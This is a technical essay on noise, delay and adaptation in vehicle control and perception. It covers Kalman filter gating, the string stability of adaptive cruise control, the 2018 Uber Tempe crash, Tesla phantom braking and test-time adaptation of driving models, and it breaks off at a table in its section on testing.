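A self-driving car following another vehicle has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, so it has little time to average out noise, whereas a trading program can often wait for more data.

A measurement passes through several stages before it changes the car's speed, and every stage adds delay. A radar, camera or lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to the car ahead. Tracking software combines successive measurements, often from several sensors, into an estimate of that car's position and speed. The speed controller uses the estimate to choose an acceleration, and the brakes or motor take time to deliver it.

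### The cost of smoothing

Suppose a sensor measures the distance ten times a second with a typical error of 0.1 m. The simplest way to estimate the speed difference between the cars is to divide the change between two readings by the time between them. Both readings contain noise, so

speed error = √2 × distance error / time between readings

For readings 0.1 seconds apart, the error in the speed estimate is 1.4 m/s, or about 5 km/h. Comparing readings half a second apart cuts it to 0.28 m/s, but the result is an average over that half-second, so it lags by a quarter of a second. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², the estimate overstates its speed by 1.25 m/s, which cancels most of the improvement when accuracy matters most. Fitting a straight line through all six readings lowers the noise only to 0.24 m/s, with the same delay. Radar has an advantage because it can measure relative speed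 directly, from the change in frequency of the returning signal.

A simplified controller shows what the delay does. It tries only to match the speed of the car ahead:

acceleration = k × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

where k is a fixed gain and the speed difference is τ seconds old by the time the car responds. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, with frequency ω in radians per second, the follower's swings are larger or smaller by the factor

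amplification = k / √(k² + ω² − 2kω sin ωτ)

This exceeds 1 when 2k sin ωτ is greater than ω. That cannot happen if k × τ is at most 0.5, because sin ωτ is never greater than ωτ. A much looser limit, k × τ below 1.57, is enough for the follower to settle down behind a car driving at constant speed.

Let k be 1 per second, and let computing and braking take 0.35 seconds. With readings 0.1 seconds apart, the total delay is 0.4 seconds and the follower never amplifies a swing, but noise makes the commanded acceleration jump by about 1.4 m/s² several times a second, which would be very uncomfortable. Taking readings half a second apart reduces the jumps to 0.28 m/s² but raises the delay to 0.6 seconds. The follower then amplifies by 8 percent swings that last about five seconds. Lowering k to 0.8 would prevent this, but the car would respond more weakly to real braking and need a longer gap.

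### Adjusting the weight of each sensor

Most vehicles combine several sensors, commonly with a Kalman filter, which gives each sensor a weight according to its assumed noise variance, r. The right value changes during a journey. Tall buildings disturb satellite positioning, for example, and rain disturbs cameras. An adaptive filter therefore re-estimates r from its recent prediction errors. The variance of those errors should equal the filter's own predicted variance plus r, so

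estimated r = average squared prediction error − predicted variance

*A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses prediction errors from a sliding window to update estimates of the sensor noise and the noise in the vehicle's motion.

*FusionCore* (2026), a navigation filter for robots, moves its noise estimate 1 percent of the way toward the variance of the last 50 prediction errors at each update. In one demonstration, the filter initially assumed a typical satellite-positioning error of 2.5 m and took 32 seconds to reach the true value of 0.8 m. A car at motorway speed travels nearly a kilometre in that time, so such a filter would be slow to adapt to new surroundings. Its formula leaves out the subtraction above, which makes the estimate somewhat too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because a filter that underestimates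 its errors can start to reject good readings.

The standard consistency test compares each prediction error with the size the filter expected:

normalized error = prediction error² / (predicted variance + r)

If the filter's variances are right, the squared prediction error divided by its predicted variance averages 1 for a single measured quantity. Over 100 independent readings, the average should lie between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 percent of cases. A higher average means that the filter underestimates its errors.

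Engineers also apply the calculation to single readings. A filter might reject any reading with a normalized error above 9, meaning one more than three typical errors from the prediction. This keeps out stray reflections that could cause needless braking, but it depends on the filter's estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel with its position wrong by 4 m, and satellite positioning returns with a typical error of 0.8 m. If the filter estimates its own typical error at 3 m, the normalized error is 1.7 and the filter accepts the correction. If it estimates 0.5 m, the normalized error is 18, so the filter rejects a correct reading and keeps the wrong position. False signals can also gain influence over the position estimate if they agree with the predictions for a while, because the filter then gives their source more weight.

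Adaptation can itself produce this overconfidence. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) points out that a gate removes the largest errors, so the accepted readings look less noisy than the sensor is. A filter that estimates r from them will set it too low. The lower r tightens the gate, which removes more good readings and lowers the next estimate. The filter therefore influences its own feedback, even if the sensor works perfectly.

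The width of the gate determines how far r falls below the true noise variance. The table assumes normally distributed noise, a negligible predicted variance, and a filter that repeatedly sets r to the variance of its accepted readings.

| Gate width, in typical errors | Good readings rejected at first | Final r, compared with the true value | Good readings rejected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
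| 3 | 0.3% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 53% | 15% |
| 1.7 | 9% | 0 | All |

The gate shrinks the measured variance by a known factor, 0.77 for a gate of two typical errors, and Or's correction divides the variance by that factor. In a simulated tracking task, the corrected noise estimate stayed close to the true value, while the uncorrected one was biased. The consistency test needs the same correction, since a perfect filter with that gate would average 0.77 on its accepted readings. *FusionCore* instead sets a minimum for the noise estimate. This prevents collapse whatever the shape of the noise, but someone has to choose the minimum in advance.

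### String stability

A car that follows well by itself can still contribute to a traffic jam. If a car's speed oscillates slightly at some frequency, the speed of the car behind it will eventually oscillate at the same frequency with G times the amplitude. A line of identical cars is string stable if G is at most 1 at every frequency.

The amplification factors multiply along the line of cars. If each car amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, the disturbance is 2.6 times as large after ten cars and 6.7 times as large after twenty. A 5 km/h drop in speed at the front becomes a 13 km/h drop at the tenth follower. In a line of different cars, one that damps the disturbance can offset others that amplify it.

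Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen time gap to the car ahead, is the most widely tested case. The name is misleading, because the system mostly adapts the car's speed and not its own settings. Manufacturers keep the software secret, but researchers can reproduce its behaviour fairly well with a fixed rule:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × speed difference

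where T is the time gap. From the general conditions that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give, this rule is string stable without delay only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A longer time gap or a stronger response therefore helps. Delay makes the requirement stricter.

### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car through a set pattern of speeds, while satellite receivers tracked both cars. The researchers used data from over 1,200 miles of driving to fit the rule above, with an added delay, to each test car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen fitted controllers were string unstable.

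They then put seven cars of the same model behind a lead car at 50 mph, and the lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each following car slowed more than the one before. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, so its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to about 25 mph over the seven cars, or about 23 percent per car on average. The fitted model had predicted a lowest speed of almost 34 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

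Gunter and his co-authors fitted delays between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds, including any time spent filtering noisy measurements. They allowed no delay above 1 second, and three of the fourteen values were above 0.99, so the true delays may have been longer. But removing the delay would not have made the cars string stable, because their fitted values of k₁T² + 2k₂T range from 0.30 to 0.90, far below the required 2.

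The model in the eight-car test would have needed a k₂ of about 1.2 at its shortest gap setting, instead of 0.34. With the model's 0.95-second delay, such a strong response would amplify disturbances, and it would also pass on three and a half times as much noise from the speed measurement. The designer would also have to shorten the delay, which would leave less time for smoothing. Korbmacher et al. attribute the instability mainly to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars respond slowly.

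Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a moderate number of string-unstable cars could still damp some disturbances instead of amplifying them. The seven-car study did not compare cruise control with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances.

Korbmacher and colleagues report mostly similar results from other tests. Ten cars on a Hungarian test track in 2021 were string unstable. When seven cars travelled almost 500 km on public roads, lines of more than three or four became too unstable to be safe. Unlike Gunter's tests, one collection of experiments found that long time gaps promoted stability. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that current cars may fail even the easier requirement of stability in a short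 line.

### Newer cars and larger data sets

The problem persists in at least some newer cars. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, tested a 2024 Ford Mustang Mach-E followed by two 2023 Kia Niros, all electric and under cruise control. They compared ordinary driving with one-pedal mode, in which releasing the accelerator brakes the car, over four patterns of speed changes. In all eight combinations, the spread of speeds grew from each car to the next, by an average of 7 to 49 percent per car. One-pedal mode usually made the spread smaller but did not stop it from growing. The test used only three cars and few runs, so it cannot show how common this is among new models.

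Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, had far more data but measured amplification less directly. They fitted a car-following model to over ten million four-second segments of driving, recorded from human drivers, cars with commercial cruise control, and self-driving test vehicles such as Waymo's. They then simulated lines of 100 vehicles with different shares of automated cars. For the least stable mixes, the table gives the front-to-back amplification that 5% of the simulated lines exceeded.

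| Speed | Amplification over 100 vehicles |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | About 3.5 |
| 20 m/s | About 1.4 |
| 30 m/s | Below 1.05 |

Even 3.5 corresponds to only about 1.3 percent per car, so a test with two or three cars could easily miss it. The amplified swings were also slow, lasting about a minute or more. The recorded segments were much shorter, so the amplification was predicted from the fitted equations, not observed directly. Lines were generally least stable when most cars were automated and drove one behind another. Mixing in human drivers partly interrupted the build-up.

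Radio links between cars can avoid the trade-off between noise and delay. If a car broadcasts its acceleration, the car behind doesn't have to infer it from a series of noisy distance measurements. In a four-car test that Korbmacher and colleagues review, ordinary cruise control was string unstable, but a version with radio links was string stable. The links only help if other cars have compatible equipment, and few do.

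### Adapting to load and grip

A speed controller that adapts to the car's load could become string unstable if it estimates the car's mass badly. Suppose it divides the driving force by the acceleration to estimate the mass, then multiplies its force commands by the result. If a 2,000 kg car is climbing a 1 percent slope that the controller does not account for, about 200 newtons of the driving force goes to overcoming gravity. The estimate is then about 5 percent too high when the car accelerates at 2 m/s², and almost 50 percent too high at 0.2 m/s².

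A mass estimate that is 50 percent too high makes every response 50 percent stronger than intended. In the speed-matching controller above, this raises k from 1 to 1.5. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, k × τ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the controller, which previously amplified no swings, now amplifies some by 8 percent. The car may still feel normal to its passengers. Updating the estimate only during strong acceleration avoids most of the error, and capping it at the car's maximum permitted weight limits the rest.

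Grip is harder to estimate because a car responds in much the same way on wet and dry roads until its tyres approach their limit, so gentle driving doesn't produce the data needed. Freezing the estimate until the next hard manoeuvre stops it from drifting, but the car may then drive onto ice using a dry-road value. When the data contain little information about grip, a cautious fixed limit on speed and braking demand is safer, though it makes the car slower than necessary on good roads.

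### Noise that starts traffic waves

Noise can also start stop-and-go waves in a line of cars that would be string stable without it. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 identical cars on a 231-metre ring road, copying a Japanese experiment in which human drivers produced a jam with no obvious cause. The simulation uses a car-following rule that damps small disturbances whatever its settings, and adds random errors to each car's measurement of the gap ahead.

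Waves appeared when the typical error exceeded about 2.6 m, or 35 percent of the average gap, and mean speed fell by about 15 percent. With an error of 2.8 m, a wave formed after about two minutes. In related simulations with noise in the acceleration, *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* (2025) found that waves formed sooner with stronger noise.

The errors slow the car on average because the rule responds more strongly when the gap looks too short than when it looks too long. At the average speed and gap in the simulation, underestimating the gap by 2.6 m makes a car brake at 0.88 m/s², while overestimating it by 2.6 m makes it accelerate at 0.43 m/s². If both errors are equally common, the car decelerates at an average of about 0.23 m/s².

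This fits one of the remedies that worked. Adding a constant 0.2 m/s² to every car's acceleration removed the waves, and so did making every response 20 percent stronger. Both remedies have drawbacks, because the first shortens the time gap from 0.9 to 0.8 seconds at the average gap, and the second can make the ride uncomfortable. In preliminary simulations, the same changes did not remove waves caused by delay, so an engineer has to know whether noise or delay is responsible before choosing a remedy.

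The simulations show that noise alone can cause waves, but not that noise from car sensors causes them on real roads. Korbmacher and his co-authors varied the noise instead of measuring it, and 2.6 m is a very large error for a radar at such short range. When they made errors persist for about five seconds, the threshold was a typical error of about 10 m, which is more than the average gap. Human drivers may misjudge distances badly enough for noise to matter, but delay is the better-supported explanation for why commercial cruise control is unstable.

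### Automated cars that damp waves

Automated control can also remove waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment in which 21 or 22 cars drove round a 260-metre ring. People drove all of them at first, and a wave formed within about 90 seconds. One car then switched to a wave-damping strategy, and the wave faded. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave came back when that car returned to ordinary human driving, which is good evidence that the one car had made the wave fade. In some runs, a trained human driver controlled the car's speed, so the strategy mattered more than automation itself.

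Unlike the cruise controls that Gunter tested, wave-damping cars keep a steadier speed and let the gap ahead grow and shrink, so the cars behind them have less to react to. On a ring road, a single car can smooth all the traffic because every wave eventually reaches it. An open road has no such loop, and other drivers can move into the gap.

The US research project CIRCLES tried the approach on an open road in November 2022, with 100 automated vehicles on the I-24 motorway near Nashville. The I-24 MOTION roadside cameras tracked all the traffic around them. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single controlled vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the speed differences between vehicles. Another study from the trial tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which improved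 traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves, according to Korbmacher and colleagues' review of cruise control.

These results show that automated cars do not necessarily make traffic less stable, but the results are harder to interpret than those of the ring experiment. Motorway traffic changes from minute to minute, so researchers cannot rerun the same traffic without the controlled vehicle. A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off at random times over many days and compare the camera records.

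## Self-driving vehicles: unstable perception and models updated on the road

A self-driving car has to determine whether an object is there before it can keep a safe distance from it. Its detector may find something in one camera frame, lose it in the next and then find it again. If the car brakes at the first detection, it will sometimes brake for nothing, but waiting for confirmation will sometimes make it brake too late.

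Suppose a detector checks the road ten times a second and reports an object that isn't there in one frame out of 1,000. A car that brakes for every detection would brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Waiting for three detections in a row would reduce this to about once in 28,000 hours if the errors were independent. But they may not be. A reflection from a metal sign can last half a second, which is long enough to cause three false detections in a row. Waiting also delays braking for real objects. If the detector finds a real object in only 70 percent of frames, three detections in a row take 0.64 seconds on average, compared with 0.14 seconds for one. At 45 mph, the car travels another 10 metres in that extra time.

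Gentle braking during the wait makes both mistakes less harmful. At 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 29 metres, just short of an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If it waits one second before braking, it hits the obstacle at 36 mph. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during that second and then at 7 m/s², it hits at 26 mph. In a false alarm, the passengers feel only a second of mild braking.

### The Tempe crash

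On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph under computer control, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

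| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
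| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected her early, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software did not correctly predict where she was going. It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a presumed goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no presumed goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

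Each new label therefore had the same effect as a false alarm from a change detector that restarts a model from scratch. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian would have crossed about 6 metres of road between the first detection and the emergency. If each position had the 0.1-metre error from the earlier car-following example, two positions measured four seconds apart would give her speed to within about 0.04 m/s. With only a tenth of a second between them, the error would be as large as her walking speed.

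The lost history is only part of the explanation. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label remained "bicycle", but the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because a full second of sideways movement did not override the goal it had presumed. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to track her movement.

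### The one-second hold on braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's software planned a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second.

Uber had added this hold, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The hold applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

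If the danger remained after the hold, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed, provided that this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, without using full braking to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Some accounts, such as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, say the system alerted the operator when the hold began, but the final report states that it gave no alert then.

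The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the hold's effect. When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from her, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so it could brake harder than the software allowed. Immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber later permitted, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

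The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit.

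### The causes of the crash

The evidence indicates that Uber's software was not learning on the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's other test cars of the same model ran the same system. Uber calibrated the sensors about every six months or after replacing one, and had last calibrated this car's sensors five days before the crash. The software's estimates of objects' positions changed many times during the drive, but its rules for predicting paths and braking did not. The crash therefore shows how fixed rules can fail when perception is unstable, and provides no evidence about the dangers of adaptation.

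The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

They also held that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which is common when people supervise a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one in autumn 2017. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

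The one-second hold on braking was meant to prevent needless braking, but it relied on the operator to recognize and handle a real emergency in that time, and the system did not alert her when one began. The company had trained its operators for pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, so it knew that its cars would encounter them.

After the crash, Uber removed the hold and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

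Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased after these changes. But its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so their record is weak evidence of how often the software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### Braking for nothing

Tesla accounts for the largest set of public complaints about needless braking discussed here. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected braking in an estimated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received about 300 reports by then, or about one for every 2,300 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 45 reports for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026.

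NHTSA closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a drop in reports and little evidence of hazard. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not shortened the gap to the car behind enough to cause a collision. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem.

The figures suggest that the problem became less common, but they do not measure how often the cars braked for nothing. Drivers may stop reporting a fault once they are used to it, and the first 300 reports did not come from a single calendar year. A manufacturer can also reduce false alarms by making its cars slower to brake for real hazards. To judge the updates properly, a regulator would need to compare false alarms with missed or late braking over the same distance.

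Even a very low error rate produces complaints in a large fleet. At one false alarm per 28,000 hours, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would together brake unnecessarily about 36 times a day. More manufacturers will face this trade-off as the US mandate for automatic emergency braking takes effect. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to delay the deadline.

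### Updating a driving model while it drives

Unstable perception often has a cause that lasts for minutes, such as fog or a dirty lens. In these cases, test-time adaptation could help by adjusting the model to the conditions. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for end-to-end models, which turn camera images into a planned path within one trained system.

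The method creates its own feedback from two signals. The first is the entropy of the model's perception outputs, the signal that Tent uses, which can reward confident mistakes. The second compares an earlier plan with what happened. If the model predicted from the previous frame that the car would now be 5 metres further on, and the car has moved 5.4 metres, the error is 0.4 metres. The update tries to reduce

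loss = average entropy + λ × (predicted position − observed position)²

where λ sets the weight of the second signal and is normally 1.

The method changes only the scales and offsets in some of the layers that keep signals within a normal range. In UniAD, one of the models tested, these make up 30,208 of about 132 million parameters. The abstract reports an average share of 0.11 percent across models, but the counts in the paper work out to about 0.01 percent.

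Each update goes through four steps:

1. The method proposes new settings that should lower the loss.
2. It limits each setting to within 0.005 of a reference value.
3. It runs the earlier frame through the model with the old and the new settings. It keeps the new ones only if they predict the car's present position more accurately.
4. It moves the reference 20 percent of the way toward the settings it kept.

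Because the reference moves, the cap limits how fast the settings drift but not how far. After ten updates, the original settings make up only 11 percent of the reference. A setting that is always at the cap can move by 0.001 per update, or by 1 after 1,000 updates, which is large for a scale that typically starts training at 1. A cap centred on the original settings would limit the total drift too.

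The rejection test is also weaker than Settlement, the method that checks a language model's updates on independent text, because the rejection test uses the same observed position that the update was fitted to. It can catch an update that raised confidence but made the position prediction worse, but not one that fits a wrong position reading.

### Results with noisy images and positions

Fang and colleagues tested six models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They measured path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took, over the next one, two and three seconds. They also measured how often the planned path would have led to a collision. The table shows the results for UniAD, which had a path error of 0.94 metres and a collision rate of 0.29 percent on clean data.

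| Disturbance | Path error, frozen (m) | Path error, adapted (m) | Collisions, frozen | Collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe image noise | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.95% | 0.72% |
| Severe fog | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| Snow | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.97% | 0.84% |
| Position error of 1 m, heading error of 2°, motion blur | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.30% | 0.32% |
| Position error of 4 m, heading error of 10°, motion blur | 4.05 | 4.06 | 2.68% | 1.43% |

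Across the six models, adaptation recovered an average of 36.4 percent of the path accuracy lost to image noise and reversed an average of 30 percent of the increase in collisions. Excluding one model lowers the path accuracy average to about 25 percent. Noise had increased that model's path error by only 0.02 metres, so a tiny improvement counted as a 95 percent recovery.

Position noise affects this method more than a frozen model because it enters the feedback as well as the inputs. If two position readings have independent errors of 4 metres, the distance between them has an error of about 5.7 metres. A car at 30 mph travels only 6.7 metres in half a second, so the second signal then contains almost as much noise as movement. This may explain why the gain in path accuracy disappeared. Collisions still fell, possibly because the entropy signal does not use the observed position.

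UniAD's large gain with a 1-metre position error was unusual. Three of the other models recovered less than 10 percent of their lost path accuracy in the same test. Fang and his co-authors varied the size of the position error only for UniAD, so it is unclear at what error size the method would stop helping the others.

The method did little harm on clean images, where it reduced path error by an average of 1.9 percent and collisions by 3.4 percent across five models. It also helped a model trained only in Boston drive in Singapore, in a test with no artificial noise. In the One-North district, path error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and the collision rate from 0.45 to 0.25 percent, though both remained well above the Boston figures of 0.61 metres and 0.01 percent.

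### Removing the safeguards

To find out what each safeguard contributed, Fang and colleagues removed them from UniAD one at a time under severe image noise.

| Version | Path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.38 | 0.95% |
| Complete method | 1.25 | 0.72% |
| Without the moving reference | 1.32 | 0.85% |
| Without the cap on change | 1.31 | 0.92% |
| Without rejection | 1.28 | 0.96% |
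| Without all three | 1.32 | 0.81% |

Without rejection, the model planned more accurate paths than the frozen one, but its collision rate was 0.01 percentage points higher. That difference is too small to show that adaptation did harm, but adaptation no longer reduced collisions. Oddly, removing all three safeguards led to fewer collisions than removing rejection alone. The safeguards may interact, or the collision rates may be too noisy to rank the versions reliably.

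With the safeguards on, the position feedback signal alone reduced path error to 1.29 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.99 percent. The entropy signal alone lowered the collision rate to 0.83 percent but hardly changed path error, at 1.37 metres. A car with a small average path error can still be in the wrong place when another vehicle is close, so a developer who looked only at path error would have preferred the less safe version.

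These tests were too short to reveal slow drift. The method restored the original settings at the start of each recorded scene, and the detailed results within scenes cover only 35 frames. In frames 21 to 25, adaptation without the safeguards made another model, SparseDrive, perform worse than its frozen version, while the complete method still improved performance. A car that adapted for hours without a reset could still fail, as Sójka and colleagues' slow teacher did over repeated passes.

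### When the model controls the car

Most of these results come from open-loop tests, which gave the position signal an advantage it would lose on the road. The observed position in the recordings was where someone else had driven the car, so matching it taught the model to copy that person's driving.

Suppose fog leads the model to plan a movement of 4 metres when the recorded driver moved 5. The signal shows an error of 1 metre, and the update corrects the plan. If the model were in control, the car would move about 4 metres, as planned. The prediction would match the observation, so the signal would show almost no error, even if the plan was dangerous. The signal would still show skidding or a failure to follow the plan, but it would contain little independent information about where the car should have gone.

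A second set of tests, on a benchmark called NAVSIM, comes a little closer to real driving. Each of seven models made one update and then planned a path, which a simulator followed while the other traffic did not react to the car. Adaptation recovered an average of 9.3 percent of the score lost to image noise. One model that had lost only one point again raises the average, and the other six averaged about 6 percent.

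The main text describes one closed-loop case. A simulated car without adaptation sideswiped a vehicle that cut in, while the adapted car finished the route without a collision. The appendix reports a larger test of five models on ten simulated routes, all with severe image noise. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, and higher is better.

| Model | Driving score, frozen | Driving score, adapted | Routes with a collision, frozen | Routes with a collision, adapted |
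|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TCP-traj | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SimLingo | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In total, the frozen models had collisions on 33 of 50 runs and the adapted ones on 28, compared with 18 for frozen models with clean images. This is encouraging but weak evidence. One model accounts for three of the five avoided collisions, and TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation than with clean images, which suggests a lot of chance variation. Where Fang and colleagues had results for several versions of their method, they reported the one with the highest driving score, which favours adaptation.

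A fairer test would fix one version in advance and run it on many more routes. It would also have a frozen copy drive while another copy adapts, as in the fixed-generation tests of language models. This would show how much less useful the position signal becomes when the adapting model influences it.

### Other ways to adapt a driving model

Most earlier methods of test-time adaptation come from image classification. Fang and colleagues tried some of them on UniAD under image noise. With their original entropy signals, the best of these methods lowered the collision rate from 0.95 to 0.84 percent. When the researchers also gave them the position signal, one method, EATA, reached 0.74 percent, almost the same as the 0.72 percent of the researchers' own method. The choice of feedback therefore seems to matter more for collisions than the particular safeguards, although the researchers' method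 had a clearer lead in path error.

Centaur, a 2025 method that Fang and colleagues describe but do not test, takes its feedback from planning. It sorts the model's candidate paths into groups by direction, then updates the model to make it more certain which group to choose. If the model gives equal probability to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the update pushes it toward one side. Centaur makes no comparison with past movement, so position noise cannot enter that way. However, the feedback also contains no evidence about which side is safe, so the model can become more certain of a bad choice.

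Fang and colleagues leave open when a car should start, pause and resume adaptation, and how large its updates should be as conditions change. Their updates took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame, and 47 milliseconds for UniAD, on data-centre processors. A car's computer might take longer, which would matter if the updated settings had to be ready before the next plan.

### Settings that change on the road and settings that wait for a release

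The Tempe records show how one company divided live changes from changes to its software.

| Part of Uber's system | When it changed |
|---|---|
| Labels, positions and predicted paths of nearby objects | Continuously during a drive |
| Estimate of the car's own position on a stored map | Continuously during a drive |
| Sensor calibration | About every six months, or after replacing a sensor |
| Rules for predicting paths and emergency braking | In new software versions |

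Only the calibration values and the rules are settings, because labels and position estimates change constantly even in a car that doesn't learn. Uber's staff learned from its drives by regularly reviewing recorded video while developing the software.

Keeping people involved in adapting the software prevents one bad reading from changing how a car drives, but it can also delay useful updates for a long time. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software still did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal.

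Tesla also used software updates to address unexpected braking. Neither case rules out that today's cars adjust smaller settings while driving, such as a sensor's estimated noise or the car's estimated mass. A statement that a car "does not learn while driving" may refer only to its neural networks. Anyone assessing such a car should ask for a list of every setting that can change between software releases, along with the signal that changes each one and the limits on its value.

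## Testing, monitoring and stopping an adaptive system

An adaptive model is worth deploying only in conditions where it outperforms the same model with its settings fixed. An engineer can find the limits of those conditions before release by making the feedback steadily worse until the fixed model performs better.

### Where adapting becomes worse than standing still

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the approved model, run both versions on the same clean record, and score them against the true values.
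2. Add random noise to the feedback at rising levels, and note the level at which the adaptive version's average error exceeds the frozen copy's.
3. Repeat with a constant bias, a delay and missing readings, first one at a time and then together.
4. Run everything again in a closed loop, where each version's output affects what it measures next.
5. Allow live adaptation only at fault levels well below the ones that made it lose.

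The formula for tracking a moving target shows what such a test would find. With q = 0.01 and an adaptation rate of 0.095, the adaptive model's mean squared error is

P = 0.0453 + 0.0499 × r

where r is the noise variance, normally 1. The frozen copy ignores the readings, so noise cannot affect it, but its expected squared error grows by 0.01 with every step. If an operator resets it to exactly the right value every 30 steps, its mean squared error is the average of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.30, which is 0.155. Adaptation therefore loses once r passes about 2.2, when the typical noise is only 1.5 times its normal size.

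The table gives the break-even level for each fault. In the last three rows, r stays at 1.

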